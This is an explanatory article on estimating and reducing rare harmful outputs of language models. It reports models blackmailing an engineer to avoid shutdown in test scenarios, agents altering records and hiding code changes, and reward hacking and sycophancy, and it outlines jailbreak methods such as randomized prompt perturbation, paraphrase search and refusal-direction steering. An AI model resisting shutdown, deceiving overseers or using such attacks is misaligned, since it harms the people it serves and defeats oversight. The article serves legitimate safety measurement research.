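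The formula with a single p describes one request, and different requests have different values of p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these values with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For many attempts N, the share of requests that have not yet failed is then approximately

C × N^(−α)

where α is small when many requests have a very low p, and C is a constant. The requests with the lowest probabilities therefore determine how quickly the curve rises after many attempts.

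Beyer and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this pattern of slow growth. The model gave at least one harmful response to 46% of requests within 50 samples and to 65% within 1,000. If every request had the same p, 46% within 50 samples would rise to nearly 100% within 1,000. Fitting the power law to the two measured figures gives an α of about 0.14 and predicts 75% after 10,000 samples, close to the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues measured for the same model. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two teams used different requests and different thresholds for harm. The same curve would reach 90% only after almost six million samples per request.

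These numbers show that harmful responses remain possible after safety training, but many are too common to support the claim that training never samples them. A response that usually turns up within 50 samples has a probability of several percent, and even one with a probability of 1% would appear in about one in seven groups of 16 samples. If the developer's training prompts included similar requests, reinforcement learning had many opportunities to correct the response. It would then have survived for some other reason, such as too few training steps or a reward model that failed to penalize it.

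Ten thousand samples are too few to estimate the probability of much rarer responses. If a request produces no harmful response in that many attempts, the probability of one could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or it could be one in a billion.

Safety training still made harmful responses much less likely. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the Llama 2 base model complied with most harmful instructions on the first attempt, whereas a chat model complies with half of harmful requests only when given up to 100 attempts at each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues describe the remaining failures as possible evidence of "probabilistic suppression" and warn that their results don't show what knowledge the model's weights retain. The five models that Angell and colleagues tested were small and did not reason at length before answering, so the exact percentages may not carry over to leading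 systems.

### Selecting the best of n

In best-of-n selection, a rare response has n chances to appear, but it is returned only if the scorer ranks it first. Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses have a flaw and the scorer ranks those responses above all others. With n = 100, selection returns a flawed response 9.5% of the time. If the scorer ranks them last, selection returns one only when all 100 responses are flawed, which never happens in practice. Choosing at random among the 100 would leave the rate at 0.1%.

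Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula that covers the cases in between. Let U be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties are negligible, best-of-n selection multiplies that response's probability by

n × U^(n−1)

| Position among the model's responses | Factor at n = 10 | Factor at n = 100 |
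|---|---|---|
| Very top | 10 | 100 |
| 99th percentile | 9.1 | 37 |
| 95th percentile | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 90th percentile | 3.9 | 0.003 |

At n = 100, a flawed response becomes more likely only if it scores in about the top 4.5%. A response at the 95th percentile becomes more likely under mild selection but less likely under strong selection. Selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so best-of-100 can raise a one-in-a-million failure to at most one in 10,000. This is less than the thousandfold increase from T = 2 in the two-token example.

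The title of that work refers to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Best-of-n selection makes a model more sycophantic only if sycophantic answers are over-represented among its highest-scoring responses. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar condition for KL-penalized reinforcement learning. There, rare responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the effect as the pressure to score well increases.

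A scorer can therefore be right on average and still choose badly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. They also show that the benefit of adding candidates depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. If the errors follow a normal distribution of constant width, an extremely high score is still good evidence of quality, and more candidates keep helping. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off above the average. If extreme errors are more common still, as in a Student's t distribution, the highest scores come to reflect mostly luck, and the selected responses eventually become no better than average. If the errors are largest for bad responses, selection can end up worse than choosing at random.

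*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or changes direction exactly once. Developers worry about a rise followed by a fall, because a test with few candidates shows only the rise.

### Flawed scorers in practice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used the preference model behind Claude 2, a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, to choose among up to 4,096 responses from a deliberately sycophantic model. The chosen responses were truthful more often than unselected ones, but much less often than those chosen by an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful responses.

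In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed accuracy rise and then fall as they sampled more answers. They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with an open reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

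Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual responses. A reward model is trained on typical responses and is less reliable on others, and a larger sample contains more unusual responses that the reward model might overrate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also treats outputs that the original model was unlikely to produce as most prone to exploiting the scorer.

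To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. This network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from each response's reward score. Accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward score and selecting only for low prediction error raised BigBench-Hard accuracy further, to 22.1%. The reward model was evidently lowering accuracy there by giving strange answers high scores.

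Such failures are far from universal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 candidate responses per prompt. The responses scored in the top eighth were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Three of these reward models made the results worse as soon as there was more than one candidate. With one of them, the share of correct programs was 17 percentage points lower at n = 32 than with no selection.

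Results from those 32 candidates can't rule out problems when the number of candidates, n, is larger. Gui and colleagues prove that a scorer flaw limited to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. A scorer that overrates a one-in-a-million response could therefore pass every test with a few hundred candidates. On-policy training fails to correct the response for the same reason, because the response is too rarely sampled.

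The problem also occurs in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as n grows, selection increasingly favors actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions helped only modestly, because spreading it too widely discards useful information from the scorer.

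### An attacker's repeated attempts

An attacker who draws k responses also selects among them, but always picks a harmful one if there is one, so the chance of success is again 1 − (1 − p)^k. A developer's well-designed scorer offers no protection if the attacker can see all the responses.

Best-of-n jailbreaking, which can be confused with best-of-n selection, is an attack in which software randomly changes the request on each attempt, such as by shuffling letters or altering capitalization, until one version succeeds. Because the attack combines repeated sampling with changes to the prompt, its success rate can't be compared directly with the results for unaltered requests.

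*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares this attack on the same models before and after additional safety training. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 2-7B before the training and 14% after it. For Gemma 2-2B, the rate fell from 82% to 12%. Training can therefore make failures much harder to find, even with thousands of attempts.

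That comparison covers a complete safety method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The experiments with unaltered requests measured only finished models, most of which had gone through several kinds of training. To learn how reinforcement fine-tuning affects a rare response, researchers would need to sample thousands of responses to the same requests from one model immediately before and after that stage.

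## What happens when prompts and situations differ from those in training?

Repeated sampling uses the same prompt each time, but real users rarely word a request exactly as a safety test does. Small differences in wording can make a rare response common, even when the user isn't trying to get around a refusal.

### Ordinary rewording

Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated the elicitation probability of every version for several safety-trained models. For one request, which asked for help spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.3 in 10 million chance of responding harmfully to the original wording and a 28% chance for the worst paraphrase, about two million times as high. For the same request, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4 and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

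The smallest of these figures are the least certain. A 95% chance of seeing even one response with a probability of 1.3 in 10 million would take about 23 million samples, so the researchers relied on an indirect method, which the next section explains. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates also favors estimates that are too high by chance. To check the high ones, they drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful response:

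| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, although not all of it comes from wording alone. Most of the paraphrases kept the meaning of the request, but a few softened it. One replaced a word for spying with a milder one, and another dropped an explicit mention of violence. If a model answers these versions more often, that is partly because they ask for something less harmful.

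The overall rate of a behavior depends on its average rate across wordings, and one bad wording can dominate that average. Suppose users choose equally among the original request and its 25 paraphrases, and only the worst paraphrase ever leads to harm. If that paraphrase leads to harm 28% of the time, the average is 1.1%, about 80,000 times the rate estimated from testing the original wording alone.

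Rewording also makes it harder to distinguish an unlikely response from an unusual situation. A million samples from the original wording have an 88% chance of containing no harmful response, while a single group of 16 responses to the worst paraphrase has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. On-policy training can easily find and correct the failure, but only if it includes a wording that elicits it often enough. Angell and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which wordings the developers trained on, or whether correcting one wording would have corrected the others.

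### Jailbreaks as a search

To find a jailbreak, an attacker deliberately searches for a prompt with a high elicitation probability, so a prompt's rarity no longer offers protection. A string that ordinary users would type once in a trillion requests adds almost nothing to the everyday failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

Even an unguided search can be much faster than repeating one request. If each attempt draws one response to a randomly chosen wording, its chance of success is the average elicitation probability over the wordings being sampled. In the example with an average of 1.1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 64 attempts, compared with about 5 million attempts using only the original wording.

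A test that draws only one response per prompt would record the 28% paraphrase as safe 72% of the time.

How the success rate grows over very many attempts is less clear. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models repeated attempts with varied prompts and finds that the success rate doesn't follow a fixed power law, contrary to the usual description. Part of the reason is that every test uses a finite list of requests. While many requests remain, the share that have not yet succeeded can look like it follows a power law. Once only the hardest request is left, that share declines exponentially, at a rate set by that request. A curve fitted to a few thousand attempts therefore poorly predicts the success rate after a few million.

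The same work includes a blind human audit of 500 responses. Of the Qwen2.5-3B responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, people agreed on only 14%, compared with 79% for a second judge and 88% for responses that both had flagged. Some of the success rates in this field may be several times too high because automated judges can flag harmless responses.

### The prompting theorem

Searching for prompts that make a model show a rare behavior succeeds in practice. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt exists if the model has any nonzero probability of showing the behavior.

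They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

odds of the bad component after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

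Text that the bad component would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the model toward that component. Wolf and colleagues assume that the components are *distinguishable*, meaning that each new sentence written by the bad component raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed amount β on average. They also assume that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of γ or lower on a scale from −1 to +1. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is then enough to bring the whole model's average score within ε of γ:

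length = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The logarithm of α matters most here. With β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Weight of the bad component (α) | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1.3 |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.4 |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence to the prompt needed to elicit the bad behavior. In the tabular model of training, each further hundredfold reduction in a failure's probability takes a hundred times as long. If α, the weight of the bad component, falls in proportion to that probability, the same reduction adds about half a sentence to the prompt.

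Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt needed to elicit the behavior, but they don't rule it out. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation adds length in proportion to the instruction's length. Best-of-n selection with a perfect scorer adds ln(n)/β, or about half a sentence for n = 100 and β = 10. The behavior is harder to elicit through a conversation than through a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component.

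Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. As more of the copy's text was added to both models' prompts, the original's predictions converged on the copy's, and its behavior turned negative after roughly three sentences. A standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. In the same experiment on a model without safety training, their estimate of β was a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so easier to elicit with a prompt.

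### What the theorem assumes

The conclusion is much weaker without the mixture assumption. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence 1% of the time, independently at each position. No prompt could make its bad sentences more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it requires a component that makes up a fixed share α of all texts and stays bad throughout. Here, the share of texts that stay bad shrinks toward zero as the texts get longer.

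A mixture is a reasonable first approximation of a real language model, because the model doesn't ignore its prompt and it learned from text by many authors with different habits. But a model may also disregard part of a prompt, or write something bad and then return to good behavior. The more reliably it recovers, the less it resembles a mixture with a permanently bad component. It therefore matters for prompts as well as responses whether safety training changes what a model does after an opening that doesn't refuse.

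α is different from the elicitation probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Every behavior has a nonzero probability, but this doesn't guarantee that each one comes from a persistent component with a useful β. A dangerous response might be a one-in-a-billion sampling accident, with no surrounding style or character that a prompt could evoke.

The guarantee has a narrow scope even when its assumptions hold. It covers only the next sentence, while dangerous instructions may run to many paragraphs. Wolf and colleagues note that a longer unit of text would need different values of α and β. Their experiments tested agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, which a model can display in one sentence without expert knowledge. The theorem applies only to the model itself, so it gives no bound for a system in which separate software checks prompts and responses.

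Even if a prompt that breaks a model's alignment exists, it may be hard to find. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that when an attacker can influence a model only through the prompt, it can be impossible even to approximate how many mistakes the model makes in response to restricted requests. Attackers might then be unable to break its alignment predictably, which would make misuse less reliable but wouldn't stop someone who can try again.

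Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They divide a prompt into its subject and the wording around it, and allow an attacker to change only the wording. The attacker can move the model's probabilities over possible answers by a limited distance, and wins if harmful answers together exceed a small threshold. The attacker's chance of success is at least

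1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ)

where Φ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the attacker's reach and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γ_s measures how densely safety training has concentrated models in the region that is out of the attacker's reach. With Φ = 0.9, the bound is 80% if γ_s is 2, but zero if γ_s is 10. Successful safety training would make γ_s large, so the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", holds only if training has not already concentrated the model strongly on safe answers.

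Su and colleagues also blame the KL penalty, because it ties the trained model to a reference model that gives harmful answers some probability. This agrees with the formula for the ideal result under a KL penalty, which never reduces a probability to zero. For harmful prompts, they added a safety instruction to the reference model's prompt. With a version for direct preference optimization, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The reference therefore matters somewhat, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

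### Does safety training only redistribute probability?

Many accounts of jailbreaks rest on the idea that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, base this argument on research on reasoning, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If safety training works the same way, it makes existing refusal patterns more likely but leaves the model able to produce harmful text. They add that models learn general abilities from far more varied data than they learn refusals from, so the abilities should carry over more widely to unfamiliar prompts. In their test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, combining known techniques raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%.

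That result supports the claim about unfamiliar prompts better than the claim about redistribution. Any change to a policy redistributes probability, even one that cuts a failure from 10% to one in a trillion on every prompt anyone will ever write. The range of prompts the change covers is what matters, and a successful attack shows only that the change didn't cover that prompt. The test also used only one model and 70 prompts, and it didn't compare the model with a version from before safety training.

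### Situations that training left out

When only the wording of a prompt changes, the model is still responding in a conversation. An *agent*, a model that works toward a goal by using tools such as email or a code editor, faces choices that may never come up in a conversation. Training a model only to refuse harmful requests does not teach it what to do when it thinks of a harmful option itself.

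Anthropic's Claude 4 models had this problem. In fictional test scenarios, they and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools. They considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, that training for other abilities had caused it, or that safety training had left a gap, where the model fell back on patterns from its original training text. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

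One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training were tied to the Claude character. Another is that better safety data and more positive stories about AI both reduced misbehavior. The case against the second explanation is weaker. Misbehavior fell during reinforcement learning in a follow-up experiment, but that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show how training on programming and other tasks affected the original models.

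The behavior was common in these scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4 taking the harmful action in an average of 22% of trials across three tests. Training had missed these situations, as it had missed the planted triggers in earlier experiments, but here nobody had planted the behavior.

### What carried over

The obvious remedy is to add the missing situation, and Kutasov and colleagues tried this first. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI faces a dilemma much like those in the tests and behaves well. They compared the results with a dataset in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model gives advice:

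| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Adding situations like those in the tests helped surprisingly little when the examples showed only good actions. A far smaller set of conversations that were much less similar to the tests worked as well as close imitations, which is strong evidence that training also affects situations it doesn't include. The quality of the responses was crucial. The rate was 19% without a final step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the principles Anthropic had set out for it.

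Training on the close imitations reduced misbehavior on the tests but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did better. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such imitations, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

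Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't directly measure the effects of on-policy training. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. In one experiment that used reinforcement learning throughout, they took chat environments built around harmful requests, left the user's message unchanged, and added varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misbehavior in the agent tests fell slightly but significantly faster than with the plain chat environments. None of the modified environments required the model to act as an agent, so even superficial variety in the training prompts can help a correction generalize to new situations.

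Training before the reinforcement learning stage also affected behavior. Documents about Anthropic's principles, combined with stories of AI characters behaving well, reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Good behavior from earlier training can therefore persist through reinforcement fine-tuning, much as bad behavior can.

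OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less benefit in a similar experiment. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models differed in the expected order. In most of the chat tests, the first two scored about the same. In agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

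The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents explained principles and a character, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios. Anthropic also followed the documents with ordinary chat training that could connect them to the assistant's own behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such a connection can matter. They trained models on documents discussing different descriptions of intended behavior, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, so the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine what they would do elsewhere. Similarly, in the Alice and Bob experiments, the result on an untrained prompt depended on which characters the model already had available.

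OpenAI's experiment is also relevant to the strong form of the claim, because scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning even though the training tasks had nothing to do with safety. Behavior changed in situations outside the training set, this time mostly for the better.

Reducing misbehavior in a known scenario doesn't show how many unknown scenarios still produce it. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agent tests doesn't guarantee the same result in other situations. It doesn't guarantee the same result in the tested situations either, since a limited number of trials can miss a rare failure. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments and reported that agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on the agent's behalf.

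Such findings don't establish that the behavior was absent from training. An agent may hide a code change because no training task offered the opportunity, or because some tasks did and the scoring didn't detect it. In the second case, the behavior was sampled, and training may have rewarded it. Reports of misbehavior by agents in real use don't show whether the behavior occurred in training either, unless the developer also searches the training records for similar actions and publishes the rewards they received.

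## How can the chance of a rare response to one prompt be estimated?

The most direct way to estimate an elicitation probability is to draw many responses and count the failures. A failure with probability p has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/p responses. If n responses include no failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 responses. Counting can't distinguish between probabilities below that bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which both almost always produce a count of zero.

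Seeing one failure doesn't help much. A single failure in 10,000 responses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The standard error of a count, as a share of p, is about 1/√(np), so bringing it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p samples:

| Failure probability | Clean samples needed to rule out anything higher | Samples for a 10% standard error |
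|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

A developer may be unable to sample enough responses to learn whether training worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a version of the open model Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write code that compares secret values safely. A failure was an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand responses from each model, before and after fine-tuning, typically contained no failures. Showing that fine-tuning had made failures rarer took a few hundred thousand responses.

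### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing responses from a different model that fails often, the *proposal model*, and then correcting for the difference. Let h(x) be 1 if response x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability of the target model, the one under test, is the total probability of its failures. Multiplying and dividing by the proposal's probabilities doesn't change that total:

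p = sum over x of P_target(x) × h(x) = sum over x of P_proposal(x) × w(x) × h(x)

where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_proposal(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. A researcher can therefore estimate it by drawing n responses from the proposal, judging each one, adding up the weights w(x) of the failures and dividing by n. The weight is easy to calculate because each model gives an exact probability for any text, even text it would almost never write.

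The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. If the proposal produces a failure a thousand times as often as the target, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much.

For example, suppose p is 0.0001 and the proposal fails half the time. The failures' average weight must then be 0.0002 for the estimate to average 0.0001. If every failure has this weight, 1,000 samples contain about 500 failures and give a standard error of about 3% of p. Counting failures in ordinary samples would take 10 million samples to match that error, and 1,000 ordinary samples would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

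The ideal proposal would generate only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give p exactly. But building this proposal requires already knowing p.

### Failures that the proposal misses

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the target can produce. If it gives some kind of failure zero probability, the estimate omits that kind and stays too low however many samples the researcher draws, and a very small probability is nearly as bad.

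Suppose the target from the last example gives calm instructions in 90% of its failures and angry outbursts in the other 10%. The proposal produces an outburst half the time but calm instructions only once in 100,000 responses, so each outburst has a weight of 0.00002 and each set of calm instructions has a weight of 9. In 1,000 samples, there is a 99% chance that calm instructions never appear, in which case the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. If they appear once, the estimate is about 0.009, ninety times the true value. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average about 0.0001, so the method is unbiased, but a single estimate is unlikely to be close to the truth.

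The researcher would see no sign of a problem in the usual result. All 500 or so observed weights are equal, which normally indicates a reliable estimate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn that observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved failures.

On one programming task, Reichherzer and colleagues directly counted a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, while two versions of importance sampling gave estimates about 63 and 77 times too low. Neither estimate's confidence interval included the counted rate. None of the failing programs in the direct count were among the failures sampled from the proposal. On another task, one of the versions gave an estimate 11 times too high.

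Large overestimates are less common than large underestimates. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, but it can fall far below that value with no similar limit on how often. A tiny estimate is therefore better evidence that a failure is possible than that it is rare. Only counting gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on how good the proposal is.

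Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token in a 200-token response is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal, the response has a weight of about 17,000.

### Building a proposal by steering

Angell and colleagues make the proposal by altering the target, hoping the altered model will fail in similar ways. They use *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. They remove part of that direction at every layer and every token while the model writes. Removing more makes harmful responses more common but makes the proposal less like the target.

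They use two techniques to bring the proposal back toward the target:

- *Mixing* draws each token from a blend of the steered and original probabilities, so the proposal can produce anything that the target can.
- *Switching* uses the altered model for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. After the switch, the two models' probabilities are the same, so the weight depends only on the opening.

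Switching should work best when alignment is shallow, since the original model will then continue a harmful opening.

Mixing prevents zero probabilities but can still leave very large weights. If the original model makes up 10% of the blend at each token, the ratio can reach 10 for one token and 10 billion for ten tokens. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) bounds the weights with *defensive sampling*, which mixes the original distribution into the proposal at the level of whole samples. If 10% of complete samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

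Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with the *cross-entropy method*. They generate responses to 10% of the requests under random settings, reweight the harmful responses to reflect how often the target would write them, and pick the settings that make those responses most likely. They then use the same settings for every request. A kind of harm that never appears in the responses to that 10% has no influence on the settings.

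### How accurate the steered estimates are

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with the earlier counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, using the same requests and models as in their repeated-sampling test. Most estimates were close to the counts. Across their benchmarks, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

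They also tested for sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) in response to harmless questions. For each trait, they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. A larger language model judged whether each answer was coherent and showed the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size for both models. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

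These checks don't cover very low probabilities. The comparison excluded requests with a count of zero, so the lowest probability it included was one failure in 10,000 samples. Some estimates are far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. At that rate, it would take about 600 billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one such response. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was exactly zero, which is possible only if the proposal samples contained no harmful response.

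An independent test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, gave less favorable results. They ran the steering method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs:

| Type of harmful request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Error of the steered estimate | Expected error of one count of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
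| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 62% |

Counting would probably have done better in all three cases. But the proposal is meant to produce harmful responses more often than the target, and in this test it produced them less often for the first two types and only slightly more often for the third. The poor results may therefore come from how Liu, Didier and colleagues set up the method, which they were comparing with their own.

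False alarms by the judge can inflate the results of repeated sampling, and they limit these estimates even more. If a judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal in a million, a model that is never harmful would seem to be harmful about once in a million responses. A probability of 5 in a trillion is therefore meaningful only if the judge makes almost no such mistakes. Missed failures make the estimates too low, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge fails to detect.

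### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics that doesn't require an altered model. It starts with a score φ(x) that is higher for more extreme responses, and defines a *tilted distribution* that favors high scores:

P_b(x) = P_target(x) × exp(b × φ(x)) / Z(b)

Here b is the strength of the tilt and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The tilted distribution has the same form as the optimal policy in KL-penalized reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward and b in place of 1/β.

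No model generates text from this distribution directly, so Dorman and colleagues use a *Markov chain*, a process in which each text is a random modification of the one before. At each step, they cut the current response at a random point and let the original model write a new ending. If the new response scores at least as high as the old one, the chain moves to it. If it scores lower, the chain moves to it with probability

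exp(b × (new score − old score))

and otherwise keeps the old response. With b = 1, a new response that scores two points lower has a 13.5% chance of being accepted. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model itself wrote the new ending. After enough steps, the responses in the chain follow the tilted distribution.

To recover the original probabilities, they undo the tilt by weighting each response by Z(b) × exp(−b × φ(x)). They don't know Z(b) in advance, so they run the chain at a series of gradually increasing tilts. The scores from each tilt partly overlap with those from neighboring tilts, and the scores from the first tilt overlap with those of ordinary samples. These overlaps determine the scale of each set of samples relative to the next, out to scores that ordinary samples never reach. A standard statistical method called MBAR fits all the Z(b) values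 at once.

The weight depends only on the score, so the tilt amplifies all responses with the same score equally, whatever their wording. This avoids the coverage problem in principle, although the chain still has to reach those responses.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros and estimated how often its 100-token continuations would be extremely hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They compared about 4 million ordinary continuations with a set of chains that used a similar number of generated tokens, over 400 million. The ordinary samples included no texts from the far tail of the distribution, while the chains gave estimates for densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could reach. The extreme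 texts often repeated a single syllable dozens of times, which was quite likely under the model once the repetition had begun.

The estimates in the far tail are rough. Some changed by nearly their whole value when the researchers doubled the number of steps. The researchers describe these results as likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Chains with a strong tilt also tended to get stuck on one extreme, repetitive text.

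Safety failures are harder for this method because a judge often gives only a yes-or-no answer, which leaves the chain no gradual path from a refusal to a harmful response. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a graded score instead, such as a count of suspicious words. Even then, a chain that has reached a refusal may be slow to leave it, because the important tokens are often at the beginning of the response and most cuts come later. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

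### Splitting, extrapolation and retraining

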